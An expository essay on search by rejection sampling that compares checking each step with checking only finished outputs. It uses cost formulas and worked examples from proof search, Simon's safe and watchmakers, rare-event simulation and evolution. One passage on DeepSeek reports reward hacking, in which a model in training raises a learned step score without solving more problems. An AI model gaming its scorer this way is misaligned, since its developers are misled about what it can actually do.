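# Why checking each step can make searching for a rare property exponentially cheaper than checking only finished outputs

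## Searching by sampling, and the two places where a check can be put

Rejection sampling finds something rare in a random source by drawing candidates and testing each one until one passes. It requires only a test for success, not an understanding of the source, but it becomes impractical once success is rare enough. Many random sources build each candidate in stages, so a searcher can test either once at the end or after every stage. In favourable cases, testing after every stage takes exponentially less work. Researchers disagree about how common these cases are.

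A language model is the usual example of a source that works in stages. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", the model in their illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, appends it, has the model compute fresh probabilities for the longer text, and picks again. (Real models use tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

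We call anything that works this way a generator. Each unit it adds, such as a token, a line of a proof or a move in a game, is a step, and the output so far is a prefix. For example, suppose a language model writes proofs of a theorem, each exactly twenty lines long, and only one in $10^{20}$ is valid.

### How long the search takes

If every try succeeds with probability $P$, independently of the others, the average number of tries up to and including the first success is $1/P$. The computer scientist Dijkstra (1991), in *Two ways of determining an expectation value*, first gets this by summing an infinite series and then gives an argument that fits on one line. Let $x$ be the average number of tries. The first try always happens. With probability $1-P$ it fails, and the searcher is back at the start with $x$ more tries to expect. So

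$$x = 1 + (1-P)\,x, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \frac{1}{P}.$$

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Expectation* (2010) applies the same formula to show that a computer program with a 1% chance of crashing at the end of each hour runs for 100 hours on average. But a searcher who makes $1/P$ tries at something rare, the average number needed, still has about a 37% chance of finding nothing, and needs roughly $4.6/P$ tries to have a 99% chance of at least one success. Past failures don't shorten the expected wait, which is still $1/P$ more tries even after a billion failed ones.

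$P$ is small because many things have to go right in a row. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Conditional Probability* (2010) derives the product rule, which gives the chance of such a run as the chance of the first event, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both, and so on. The textbook's example is a hockey team with an even chance in its first game, a two-in-three chance after a win and a one-in-three chance after a loss. Its chance of winning the first two games is $1/2 \times 2/3 = 1/3$. The team's overall chance of winning the second game is also $1/2$, but $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$ is the wrong answer because the first result changes the odds of the second.

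To apply the rule to a proof one needs to say what "going right" means halfway through. A prefix is live if at least one continuation of it has the wanted property. A valid finished proof is a continuation of each of its own prefixes, so all of them were live, and the proof succeeds exactly when every step in turn keeps the prefix live. For an output of $n$ steps,

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n,$$

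where $p_k$ is the chance that step $k$ keeps the prefix live, given that the earlier steps did. Strictly, $p_k$ is an average over all the live prefixes that the generator might have reached by then. If every live prefix offers the same chance $p$, the per-step success probability, the formula shrinks to $P = p^n$. One line in ten is enough to produce the rarity in the example, since $(1/10)^{20} = 10^{-20}$. A machine that finished a billion proofs a second would need some three thousand years for an average search. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) raises the same objection to rejection sampling in general: the share of outputs that have the wanted property can be exponentially small.

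### Where the check goes

A whole-output check tests whether an output has the wanted property, and it works only on finished outputs. A test suite is one example, since it needs a complete program to run. A step check is a test the searcher runs on the prefix after each new step. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, call it a process verifier, and the ideal one in their theory accepts a prefix exactly when it is live. A step check that is a learned scorer is commonly called a process reward model.

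Each kind of check comes with its own search procedure. Whole-output rejection sampling goes like this:

1. Start with an empty prefix.
2. Draw steps from the generator until the output is finished.
3. Apply the whole-output check.
4. If the output passes, return it. If it fails, discard all of it and go back to 1.

Stepwise rejection sampling discards much less at a time:

1. Start with an empty prefix.
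2. Draw one step from the generator.
3. Apply the step check to the prefix with the new step added.
4. If it fails, discard that one step and go back to 2. If it passes, keep the step.
5. If the output is unfinished, go back to 2. Otherwise return it, after a final whole-output check if the step check is fallible.

The stepwise procedure can fail when it reaches a dead end, a prefix that has passed its checks but has no good completion. In a proof limited to twenty lines, even a correct line can create a dead end, because a detour may leave too few lines to reach the theorem. A step check that verifies only the logic of each line accepts the detour. The procedure then either finishes a worthless output or, if the check rejects everything that follows, redraws the same step forever. Practical versions therefore cap the number of redraws, as an algorithm in *Verify to Amplify* (2026) does.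 After reaching the cap, the searcher can start over or backtrack, which means erasing one or more accepted steps and drawing them again.

The natural way to compare the procedures is to count the steps each one draws from the generator. Botta and colleagues count calls to the generator because, for language models, these calls often account for most of the algorithm's computation. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, use a similar measure, the number of network runs per valid output. Counted in steps, a twenty-line proof takes twenty draws, whether or not it is valid.

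The computation spent on checking should be counted separately from the draws, because the procedures check at very different rates. Whole-output rejection sampling makes one check per finished output, while stepwise rejection sampling makes one per step drawn. If a step check takes a microsecond, the time is negligible. If it requires a long search of its own, the count of step draws leaves out most of the computation.

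### What a step check has to get right

At a live prefix, a fresh step is good if it keeps the prefix live and bad otherwise. A step check's false rejection rate, $\beta$, is the share of good steps it rejects, and its false acceptance rate, $\alpha$, is the share of bad steps it accepts.

A single accuracy figure hides the difference between the two error rates, as a medical example from MIT OpenCourseWare shows. Ten per cent of people have a condition, and a test misses 10% of those who have it and wrongly flags 30% of those who don't. The same numbers apply to the proof example, where one line in ten is good, if "has the condition" is read as "is a good step". Then $\beta$ is 10%, $\alpha$ is 30%, and the check is right 72% of the time, yet only a quarter of the lines it accepts are good. A check that rejected every line would be right 90% of the time, but the search would never get past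 the first line.

A false acceptance puts a bad step into the output. To show what a false rejection can do, *Verify to Amplify* constructs a generator that, once the check rejects a correct step, produces the same useless step from then on. The searcher must then accept an incorrect step or eventually answer "I don't know".

The saving from step checks depends on three conditions, two of which are that the check is necessary and that it is near-sufficient. A check is necessary if it never rejects a good step ($\beta = 0$), so every good output would pass at every stage. For a driver trying to catch a ferry, "never take a road that leads away from the port" fails this condition if the only bridge lies inland. A check is near-sufficient if it accepts almost no bad steps ($\alpha$ close to 0). "Take any road without a barrier across it" fails this condition because many open roads are dead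 ends.

The remaining condition concerns the calibration of scores. The value of a prefix is the probability that the generator, continuing from that prefix, ends with the wanted property. A score is calibrated if it is proportional to this value. A check that only reports whether success is still possible can be right about every prefix without giving calibrated scores, because it scores a prefix with a 90% chance of success the same as one with a 1% chance.

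*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) defines value more generally, as the expected final score given the prefix. For a yes-or-no property, the expected score equals this probability. In the proof example, an empty page has value $10^{-20}$, ten good lines have value $10^{-10}$, nineteen have value $1/10$, and a dead prefix has value 0. All live prefixes of the same length have the same value in this example, so a flawless yes-or-no check already weights the candidates for the next line in proportion to their values.

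A live-or-dead check can fail on real text. JSON, a format for storing data as text, permits any number of blanks between its parts, and *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that a model generating JSON under a format check can keep printing blanks forever. Each added blank leaves the prefix live, so a live-or-dead check never rejects it. The paper describes the quantity that such a check leaves out, "expected future grammaticality", which is the probability that a continuation of the prefix results in a valid full program. This is the value of the prefix when the wanted property is validity.

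### Finding one good output, and sampling them in proportion

How much calibration matters depends on what the searcher wants. Someone looking for a proof of a theorem, or a program that does a job, needs only one good output, and any will do. Botta and colleagues mainly analyse this task and note that it is easier than sampling good outputs in the proportions in which the generator would produce them.

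Those proportions matter when the searcher wants varied outputs. Parys and colleagues test their method on generating molecules and on program fuzzing, which means feeding a program many different inputs to expose its faults. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes the goal for such tasks as sampling from the model's original distribution, restricted to the sequences that satisfy the constraint. Whole-output rejection sampling does this because it discards failures without changing the relative frequencies of the successes. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents it as the most straightforward algorithm for the purpose.

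Stepwise rejection sampling can sample from the wrong distribution even when its yes-or-no check makes no mistakes. Botta and colleagues prove this with strings of zeros and ones that must contain a zero, and three tosses of a fair coin show the same thing. Suppose we want at least one tail. Seven of the eight sequences qualify, and whole-output rejection sampling returns each with probability $1/7$. The step check must accept any first two tosses, since a tail can still come, but after two heads it accepts only a tail. Head-head-tail therefore comes up whenever the first two tosses are heads, with probability $1/4$, while each of the other six sequences has probability $1/8$.

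The skew is mild with three coins, but it can be large. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that a procedure that blocks only immediate errors keeps a prefix even when its most probable continuations are errors, which raises the probability of outputs that the generator would rarely have written.

A calibrated score removes the skew. Rohatgi and colleagues draw each step with probability proportional to the generator's own probability for that step times the value of the resulting prefix. In the coin example, an opening tail has value 1 and an opening head has value $3/4$, so the procedure picks a head first with probability $3/7$. After an opening head, a second head has value $1/2$ and a tail has value 1, so the procedure picks a second head with probability $1/3$. Head-head-tail then has the correct probability, $3/7 \times 1/3 = 1/7$.

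Rohatgi and colleagues point out that computing the values exactly is typically intractable, so in practice people use rough measures of progress or learn an approximation from sampled completions. Even a searcher who wants only one good output can't always ignore this problem. The same paper gives a constructed case in which algorithms designed to maximise the final score achieve lower scores than algorithms designed for sampling.

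Advocates of step checks argue that a searcher with a good one should use it, because the work of searching then grows in proportion to the length of the output instead of exponentially. Defenders of whole-output checks reply that only a finished output has or lacks the wanted property, so a check at the end can be exact, while a check along the way often has to guess, and wrong guesses lose or distort good outputs. Sceptics of the comparison argue that telling whether a prefix can still lead to an output with the property can be as hard as the original search, in which case the step check moves the difficulty without reducing it.

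## The case for checking each step: a product of costs becomes a sum

The argument for checking each step is simplest when the check makes no errors ($\alpha = \beta = 0$). The work each procedure takes then follows from the average wait of $1/P$ tries and the product rule for $P$.

Whole-output rejection sampling draws $n$ steps per try and needs $1/P$ tries, so its average cost in step draws is

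$$C_{\text{whole}} = \frac{n}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n}.$$

Stepwise rejection sampling redraws step $k$ until a good one turns up, which takes $1/p_k$ draws on average, and then never returns to it. Its average cost is

$$C_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{p_1} + \frac{1}{p_2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{p_n}.$$

Both formulas contain the same factors $1/p_k$. We multiply them when all the steps have to succeed in the same try, and add them when each step can be retried on its own until it succeeds. Throwing twenty dice together until all of them show a six takes about 3.7 million billion throws of the whole set. Throwing one die until it shows a six, then moving on to the next, takes about 120 throws of a single die.

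For the twenty-line proof in which one line in ten is good, whole-output sampling takes $20 \times 10^{20} = 2 \times 10^{21}$ line draws on average, and stepwise sampling takes $20 \times 10 = 200$. The number of draws also varies much less with stepwise sampling. Its standard deviation is about 42, and fewer than three searches in a hundred take more than 300 draws.

Besides a flawless check, the sum assumes that all live prefixes of the same length have the same chance of a good next step. If they don't, each term becomes the average of $1/p$ over the prefixes the search reaches, and a few poor ones can dominate it. Suppose half of all first steps lead to prefixes where the second step succeeds half the time, while the other half lead to prefixes where it succeeds once in a million. Whole-output sampling draws about 8 steps on average to find a good two-step output. Stepwise sampling draws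 about 500,000, because half the time it keeps a live prefix with only a one-in-a-million chance of a good second step.

### It matters where the difficulty sits

If one of twenty steps succeeds once in a million tries and the other nineteen succeed half the time, stepwise sampling takes $10^6 + 19 \times 2 = 1{,}000{,}038$ draws, and whole-output sampling takes about $10^{13}$. Stepwise sampling still needs about ten million times fewer draws, but nearly all of its draws go to the one hard step. Making the nineteen easier steps certain would therefore reduce the stepwise total by only nineteen draws, while reducing the whole-output total by a factor of about 500,000.

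So the rarity of good outputs doesn't by itself determine how many draws stepwise sampling needs. For a fixed $P$, the sum is smallest when every step is equally hard, and it then equals $n P^{-1/n}$, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. For $P = 10^{-20}$ and twenty steps, this minimum is the 200 draws found above. At the other extreme, if nineteen steps are certain to succeed and the twentieth succeeds once in $10^{20}$ tries, stepwise sampling needs about $10^{20}$ draws, only a factor of twenty fewer than checking only finished outputs.

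Checking each step therefore makes a search exponentially shorter only if the difficulty is spread over many steps, as it is in a long proof by routine manipulation. It doesn't help this much with a short proof that depends on one inspired line, unless the searcher can divide that line into smaller pieces and check those.

### A safe that clicks

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used a safe to make the same point about human problem solving. The lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so the correct combination is one of $100^{10} = 10^{20}$, as rare as the twenty-line proof. A person who tries combinations one by one needs about fifty billion billion tries on average, half the total. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the person can set each dial separately in about 50 tries and open the safe in about 500.

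Simon's count is half of what the sum formula gives, because a person turning a dial never tries the same setting twice. A random generator can repeat settings, so it would need 100 draws per dial on average, or 1,000 in all. This factor of two is tiny compared with the drop from $10^{20}$.

Simon thought that people solve hard problems in much this way. Someone looking for a proof transforms expressions, checks each new one for signs of progress, and continues or abandons that line of search accordingly. These signs serve the same purpose as the clicks in his lock example. But he says they come from rules of thumb, which can mislead, whereas the clicks, which a lock makes only if it is faulty, never do.

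Botta and colleagues prove a version of the safe for language generation. The generator writes strings of $D$ symbols, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the only acceptable string is the one made entirely of zeros. The proof takes two steps:

1. A complete string costs $D$ calls to the generator and is right with probability $1/2^D$. Whole-output rejection sampling therefore needs $2^D$ strings on average, or $2^D \cdot D$ calls.
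2. With a perfect step check, each position needs two calls on average before a zero appears. Stepwise rejection sampling therefore needs $2D$ calls.

At $D = 20$ the two figures are about 21 million and 40. This compares only two particular procedures, so it doesn't rule out a cleverer search that needs no step check. In this toy task such a search exists, since anyone who knows the target can write it down. For another task, though, the same paper proves that every algorithm without a step check needs exponentially many calls.

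Botta and colleagues also point out that a searcher with a perfect step check can run it on every possible next symbol at each position and keep one that passes. The whole search then takes at most $D$ times as many checks as there are symbols in the alphabet. With an alphabet of a hundred symbols, at most a hundred checks will find a good next symbol, even if the generator would produce it only once in a million draws. The method works for symbols or tokens, which form a finite list, but not for whole lines of proof, because there are far too many to try.

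### Keeping progress and noticing errors

Checking each step lets the searcher catch errors early and keep the progress made so far. Another of Simon's examples helps separate these two benefits.

Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build equally fine watches of 1,000 parts. Whenever the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart and he starts again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part, Simon calculates that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch.

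An exact calculation gives about half that. Let $q = 0.99$ be the chance of adding a part without interruption, and let $E_m$ be the average number of parts handled before $m$ in a row go in undisturbed. To get $m$ in a row, a watchmaker first gets $m-1$ in a row and then tries one more. With probability $1-q$ that last attempt fails and he is back at the beginning:

$$E_m = E_{m-1} + 1 + (1-q)\,E_m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_m = \frac{E_{m-1} + 1}{q}.$$

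Starting from $E_0 = 0$, this adds up to

$$E_m = \frac{q^{-m} - 1}{1 - q}.$$

Tempus needs a run of 1,000 and handles about 2.3 million parts. Hora needs 111 runs of ten (a hundred small units, ten larger ones and the watch itself) and handles about 10.6 parts for each run, about 1,170 in total. Tempus therefore handles just under 2,000 times as many parts as Hora.

Simon's figure is about twice as high as it should be because he treats every one of Hora's attempts as interrupted. He multiplies the ratio of attempts per completed assembly by the ratio of parts lost per interruption, using losses of 100 parts for Tempus and 5 for Hora. But nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten parts, so the average is nearer 9.6 parts per attempt. Simon himself warns against taking his figure seriously as an estimate for biology.

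Both watchmakers notice every fault. Tempus knows at once when his watch has fallen apart, yet he is still 2,000 times slower, so the whole difference in speed comes from keeping progress. If he discovered interruptions only after placing the thousandth part, he would handle about 23 million parts per watch. Noticing them at once cuts that number by a factor of ten, and building from stable units would cut it by a further factor of 2,000.

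The same formula applies to the proof if the searcher checks each line flawlessly but throws away the whole page at the first bad one. Replacing $q$ by $p = 0.1$ and $m$ by 20 gives about $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ line draws, eighteen times fewer than checking only finished proofs, but still far too many to be feasible. The fall from $10^{20}$ to 200 comes from redrawing only the bad line and keeping the good ones.

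### How much a late "no" tells the searcher

To keep the good part of a failed output, the searcher has to know where that part ends. A check of the whole output almost always fails, and a failure shows only that there is a fault somewhere. The failed proof might contain nineteen good lines or none, and the searcher discards it either way.

Suppose the test at the end also identified the first bad line, meaning the first line after which the proof can't be completed correctly. The searcher could keep everything above that line, redraw the rest and test again. Each of the twenty lines would be the first bad one nine times on average before it came out right, and each failure at line $k$ would require redrawing $21 - k$ lines. The total is $20 + 9 \times 210 = 1{,}910$ line draws, with about 181 tests. This is more than 200 draws, because the searcher wastes some work on lines below the fault,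 but it is far less than $10^{21}$, so checking only at the end can still be practical if the test also locates the fault.

Information theory puts a number on the difference. It measures answers in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely outcomes. If "yes" has probability $x$, the average information per answer is

$$h(x) = x \log_2 \frac{1}{x} + (1-x) \log_2 \frac{1}{1-x}.$$

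A step check that passes one line in ten yields $h(0.1) \approx 0.47$ bits of information per answer. A whole-output check that passes one proof in $10^{20}$ yields about $7 \times 10^{-19}$ bits. Because each whole-output check yields so little, a complete search takes $10^{20}$ of them to gain roughly 68 bits, while 200 step checks gain roughly 94.

Simon reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. He writes that any selectivity in a search amounts to feedback of information from the environment.

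### Checking every few steps

Many checks fall between the two extremes. A program may need a complete function before a test can run, and a proof checker may need a complete line. Suppose that an exact check is available after every $m$ steps, and that the searcher redraws the whole block of $m$ when it fails. A block passes with probability $p^m$, so it takes $p^{-m}$ attempts of $m$ draws each. There are $n/m$ blocks, which gives

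$$C_m = \frac{n}{m} \times m\,p^{-m} = n\,p^{-m}.$$

Setting $m = 1$ gives the stepwise cost and $m = n$ gives the whole-output cost. For an output of 100 steps, each with an even chance of being good, the costs are:

| Steps between checks ($m$) | Chance that a block passes | Average step draws | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3,200 | 640 |
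| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 102,400 | 10,240 |
| 100 | 1 in about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | about $1.3 \times 10^{32}$ | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |

The expected work grows exponentially with the distance between checks, but only linearly with the length of the output. If the checks stay ten steps apart, an output twice as long takes twice as much work. Doubling the distance between checks squares the factor $p^{-m}$. Spacing the checks further apart doesn't even reduce the number of checks here, because so many more blocks fail.

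Checking each step saves less work when steps seldom go wrong. With $p = 0.99$ and 100 steps, checking every step takes about 101 draws and 101 checks. Checking every ten steps takes about 111 draws and only 11 checks, and checking once at the end takes 273 draws and fewer than three checks. If a check takes much longer than a draw, checking less often is better, and a searcher with a generator this reliable loses little by waiting until the end.

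The formula also shows how the size of the unit being checked affects the amount of search. Suppose each line of the twenty-line proof consists of ten tokens, and each token is good with probability 0.8. A line then succeeds about one time in nine, close to the one in ten assumed so far. Checking after each line takes about 1,860 token draws for the whole proof, and checking after each token takes 250. Checking only finished proofs takes vastly more draws than either, so a searcher who can check only whole lines still gets most of the saving.

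### A general form of the comparison

The formulas so far concern yes-or-no properties and the search for a single good output. Rohatgi and colleagues generalize them to sampling good outputs in their correct proportions and to outputs with graded scores. Their version compares the generator's distribution $\pi$ with a target distribution $\pi^*$. For a yes-or-no property, $\pi^*$ is what remains of $\pi$ after all bad outputs are discarded.

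For complete outputs, the relevant quantity is the sequence-level coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{seq}} = \max_{y} \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

the largest factor by which the target makes any output $y$ more probable than the generator does. For single steps, it is the action-level coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{act}} = \max \frac{\pi^*(\text{next step} \mid \text{prefix})}{\pi(\text{next step} \mid \text{prefix})},$$

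where the maximum runs over all prefixes and next steps. The running time of whole-output rejection sampling grows with $C_{\text{seq}}$. For stepwise sampling with exact values, the paper proves a running time of about $C_{\text{act}} \times n$, up to logarithmic factors.

In the proof example, discarding the invalid proofs makes each valid one $10^{20}$ times more probable, so $C_{\text{seq}} = 10^{20} = 1/P$. A good line raises the value of the prefix tenfold, and the step ratio equals this increase, so $C_{\text{act}} = 10$. Multiplying this by the twenty lines gives 200, as before. For the all-zeros string, $C_{\text{seq}} = 2^D$ and $C_{\text{act}} = 2$, an exponential gap of the kind Rohatgi and colleagues describe.

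Because $C_{\text{act}}$ is a maximum, the bound treats every step as if it needed as many draws as the hardest one. In the uneven example, $C_{\text{act}}$ is $10^6$, so the bound is $2 \times 10^7$ draws, although the draws needed for the separate steps add up to only about $10^6$.

$C_{\text{act}}$ can exceed $C_{\text{seq}}$, although the paper states that it never does. This happens with the three coin tosses that must include a tail. The probability of each good sequence rises from $1/8$ to $1/7$, so $C_{\text{seq}} = 8/7$. But after two heads the target requires a tail, whose probability rises from $1/2$ to 1, so $C_{\text{act}} = 2$. This doesn't affect the exponential gap, which concerns cases where good outputs are rare. When good outputs are common, the step-level bound can be worse.

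### Rare-event simulation and evolution

In the 1940s, physicists had a practical reason to look for the same saving. Kahn (1948), in *Particle histories for plane slabs*, worked on using random sampling to estimate how much radiation gets through a shield. When a shield is thick, nearly every simulated particle stops inside it, so the simulation gives little information about the few that get through. Estimating the probability of getting through is harder than producing one success, but the remedy, called multilevel splitting, is closely related to checking each step. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) credits a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris with introducing it.

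Splitting places intermediate levels between the start and the rare event, such as successive depths in the shield. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) sets out the classical algorithm:

1. Simulate a number of independent paths up to the first level, and keep those that reach it.
2. Make a fixed number of copies of each survivor, and let every copy continue at random, independently of the others, towards the next level.
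3. Keep the survivors again, and repeat until the last level. If none survive at some level, report an estimate of zero.
4. Divide the number of final survivors by the number of starting paths and by the copying factors used along the way.

If one path in ten survives each level and each survivor gets ten copies, the number of paths stays roughly constant. With a thousand starting paths, twenty levels then take about 20,000 short simulations, even though the event has probability $10^{-20}$. As in stepwise rejection sampling, the method leaves the random process unchanged and saves computation by continuing only the paths that reach the next level.

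Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, work out the cost for a version that chooses its levels as it runs. Direct simulation with a relative error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(\varepsilon^2 P)$ runs. With a large population of paths, splitting takes about

$$\frac{(\ln P)^2 - \ln P}{\varepsilon^2}$$

draws, apart from the cost of sorting the paths. For $P = 10^{-9}$ and an error of 10%, these come to a hundred billion and about 45,000.

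The logarithm is squared because the task is estimation. The number of levels grows like $\ln(1/P)$, and errors accumulate across levels, so the number of paths needed at each level also grows like $\ln(1/P)$. A search for a single success does not need that second factor. Bréhier and colleagues also find that, for a given number of levels, the estimate is most precise when all levels are equally hard to pass, which matches the result for evenly spread difficulty.

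Their analysis assumes that the program can draw fresh, independent samples of paths that have already reached a given level, which they call a severe limitation in practice. The assumption is realistic for a process that moves along a line. In more dimensions, the user first has to choose a function that measures progress towards the event, just as someone searching for a proof needs a way to check each step.

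The argument also has a history in biology, where critics of Darwin have claimed that random mutation would need an impossible amount of time. Simon mentions one such calculation, by Jacobson in 1955, which left out stable intermediate forms and made the evolution of complex life look improbable. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, answer the claim with a guessing game. The player has to find a word of $L$ letters from an alphabet of $K$. If each round is a fresh guess at the whole word, the search takes $K^L$ rounds on average. If someone marks the correct letters after each round and the player keeps them, the average is approximately

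$$\frac{\ln L}{\ln\left(\frac{K}{K-1}\right)},$$

which is close to $K \ln L$ for a large alphabet.

Their example has $K = 40$ and $L = 20{,}000$, where each letter stands for one gene. There are about $10^{32{,}041}$ possible words (the paper's figure of $10^{34{,}040}$ is a slip). Wilf and Ewens give the number of rounds as about 390, and their fuller formula, which includes a constant term, gives about 414. Both numbers are smaller than the sum formula gives because the player guesses all the missing letters at once in each round. Counted letter by letter, the game takes an average of $20{,}000 \times 40 = 800{,}000$ guesses, which matches the sum formula exactly.

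In nature, natural selection takes the place of the person who marks the correct letters. A favourable version of one gene spreads through the population and stays there while others are still changing, and Wilf and Ewens regard this retention as essentially the principle of natural selection. It works as in the game only if each improvement is an advantage by itself. *A critique of Chatterjee et al* (2014) notes that the logarithmic time holds on a perfectly smooth fitness landscape with a single peak, where every correct change brings an organism closer to the best form. Real genes often depend on one another, so a change may help only in combination with others. The guessing game avoids this problem because the person who marks the letters already knows the word.

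## The case for checking only finished outputs

Most searchers have no helper like the one in the guessing game, but many have a dependable test for finished outputs. A programmer can run a test suite, a mathematician can run a proof checker, and a teacher can compare a pupil's answer with the one in the book. Defenders of whole-output checks argue that these searchers should use that test, and should consider everything a step check would require before relying on one.

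Step checks, by contrast, usually have to be learned. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried learned step checks and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its account of training a language model to reason, says that a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retells the project, lists another of the developers' reasons, that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The developers add that a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model in training finds ways to raise its score without solving more problems. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of the final model, with fixed rules that scored only the accuracy of the answer and its format.

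Other writers disagree about which kind of score is easier to exploit. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome scores as the most resistant because they depend on the true answer, and warns that models can earn step scores by writing long, empty steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates outcome scores as easier to exploit. Both can be right if the survey refers to exact tests and the guide refers to learned scorers of finished outputs, which a model can also fool.

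These objections concern training, where a model adapts to its scorer over many rounds. The risk is smaller when searching with a fixed generator, because the generator doesn't adapt. But redrawing until a step passes still selects for bad steps that the scorer fails to detect.

Whether a final check is exact also depends on what the searcher wants. Comparing a number with the known answer tests exactly whether the number is right, but it will pass a solution in which two errors cancel.

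### The price at which a step check stops paying

Suppose one step check costs as much as $c$ step draws, and leave the cost of the final check aside for now. Stepwise sampling makes one check per draw, so its total cost is $(n/p)(1+c)$. Whole-output sampling costs $n/p^n$. The two are equal when

$$c = p^{-(n-1)} - 1.$$

If a step check costs more than this, the searcher does better to wait until the end.

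| Per-step success ($p$) | Steps ($n$) | Whole-output draws | Stepwise draws | Break-even price of one step check, in draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 29 | 11 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 3.8 million | 111 | 34,000 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 273 | 101 | 1.7 |

For a ten-step output with $p = 0.9$, checking each step wastes compute if a check takes more than about 1.6 times as much compute as a draw. A learned check can easily take that much. If the checker is a model as large as the generator, one check may take about as much compute as one draw, and a checker that generates long reasoning takes far more. With $p = 0.99$ and ten steps, a check is worth running only if it takes less than a tenth of the compute of a draw.

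Advocates of step checks can reply with the same formula. Solving it for $n$ gives the length above which a check of price $c$ pays for itself:

$$n = 1 + \frac{\ln(1+c)}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

At $p = 0.9$, a check that takes as much work as 100 draws reduces the total work once outputs are longer than about 45 steps. For a check that takes as much work as 10,000 draws, the threshold is about 88 steps, so a hundredfold increase in the work per check only roughly doubles that length. The work per check therefore determines which method is better for short outputs and reliable generators, but it hardly matters for long outputs with a low $p$.

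Final checks take work too. If each takes as much work as $d$ draws, the break-even point for a step check rises to $(1 + d/n)\,p^{-(n-1)} - 1$ draws. For ten steps at $p = 0.9$, a final check equivalent to ten draws raises the break-even point from 1.6 draws to 4.2.

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies searches in which the final check takes the most work, as it can when a program has to run against hidden tests. A fallible model that takes little work to run first scores each finished output. The paper proves that, when the searcher knows how scores relate to success, the best rule is to run the final check only on outputs whose chance of passing exceeds a certain threshold. For example, suppose drawing and scoring an output takes 1 unit of work and checking it takes 20. One output in ten gets a high score, 30% of those pass, and none of the others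 do. Checking every output takes an average of $21/0.03 = 700$ units to find one that passes. Checking only the high-scoring outputs takes an average of $(1 + 20 \times 0.1)/0.03 = 100$ units, and the threshold is a 20% chance of passing.

This method saves checks without adding any step checks. It can't save draws, however, since the searcher must still finish $1/P$ outputs on average.

### Improving the generator instead

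The number of draws that whole-output sampling needs is extremely sensitive to $p$. At 100 steps, raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts it from about 3.8 million to about 270, a factor of nearly 14,000. The same improvement takes stepwise sampling from 111 draws to 101. A developer who can either build a step check or train a better generator may therefore get most of the reduction from training, without adding a check to every later search.

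*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly calculates how long a task a model can complete half the time. If every step succeeds with probability $p$ and no mistake can be undone, the length is $\ln 2/\ln(1/p)$ steps, which is about 7 at $p = 0.9$, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Seemingly small gains in per-step accuracy therefore multiply the length of task a model can complete. The formula is only a rough guide, because the paper's experiments show that real models don't keep a constant accuracy over a long task, and that they may correct their own mistakes.

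If training can raise $P$ to one in three, or even one in a thousand, sampling whole outputs is practical, and the exponential advantage of checking each step matters only where $P$ stays tiny.

$P$ may stay tiny for two reasons. First, people give better generators longer tasks. At $p = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, whole-output sampling again needs about 23 million draws, against about 1,010 for stepwise sampling. Second, a model that learns from its successes can't learn if it has none. When one output in $10^{20}$ is good, every output in any realistic training run fails. Developers can train on shorter or easier problems first, but this helps only if the skill carries over to the longer or harder ones.

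### Returning good outputs in the right proportions

Whole-output rejection sampling has another advantage, which remains even when step checks are free and flawless: it keeps good outputs in the generator's own proportions. The three coin tosses described earlier, where stepwise sampling failed to do so, are a small case of a proposition that Botta and colleagues prove for strings of any length $D$. The generator writes each symbol as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a string is good if it contains at least one 0. The proof runs as follows:

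1. Until the last symbol, the step check accepts everything, because a 0 can still come. Each prefix of $D-1$ symbols therefore comes up with probability $1/2^{D-1}$.
2. After $D-1$ ones, the check accepts only a 0, and the procedure redraws until it gets one. The string of ones ending in a single 0 therefore has the whole probability of its prefix, $1/2^{D-1}$.
3. After any other prefix, the check accepts both symbols, so every other good string has probability $1/2^D$.
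4. Whole-output rejection sampling gives each of the $2^D - 1$ good strings the same probability, $1/(2^D - 1)$, so the two procedures sample from different distributions.

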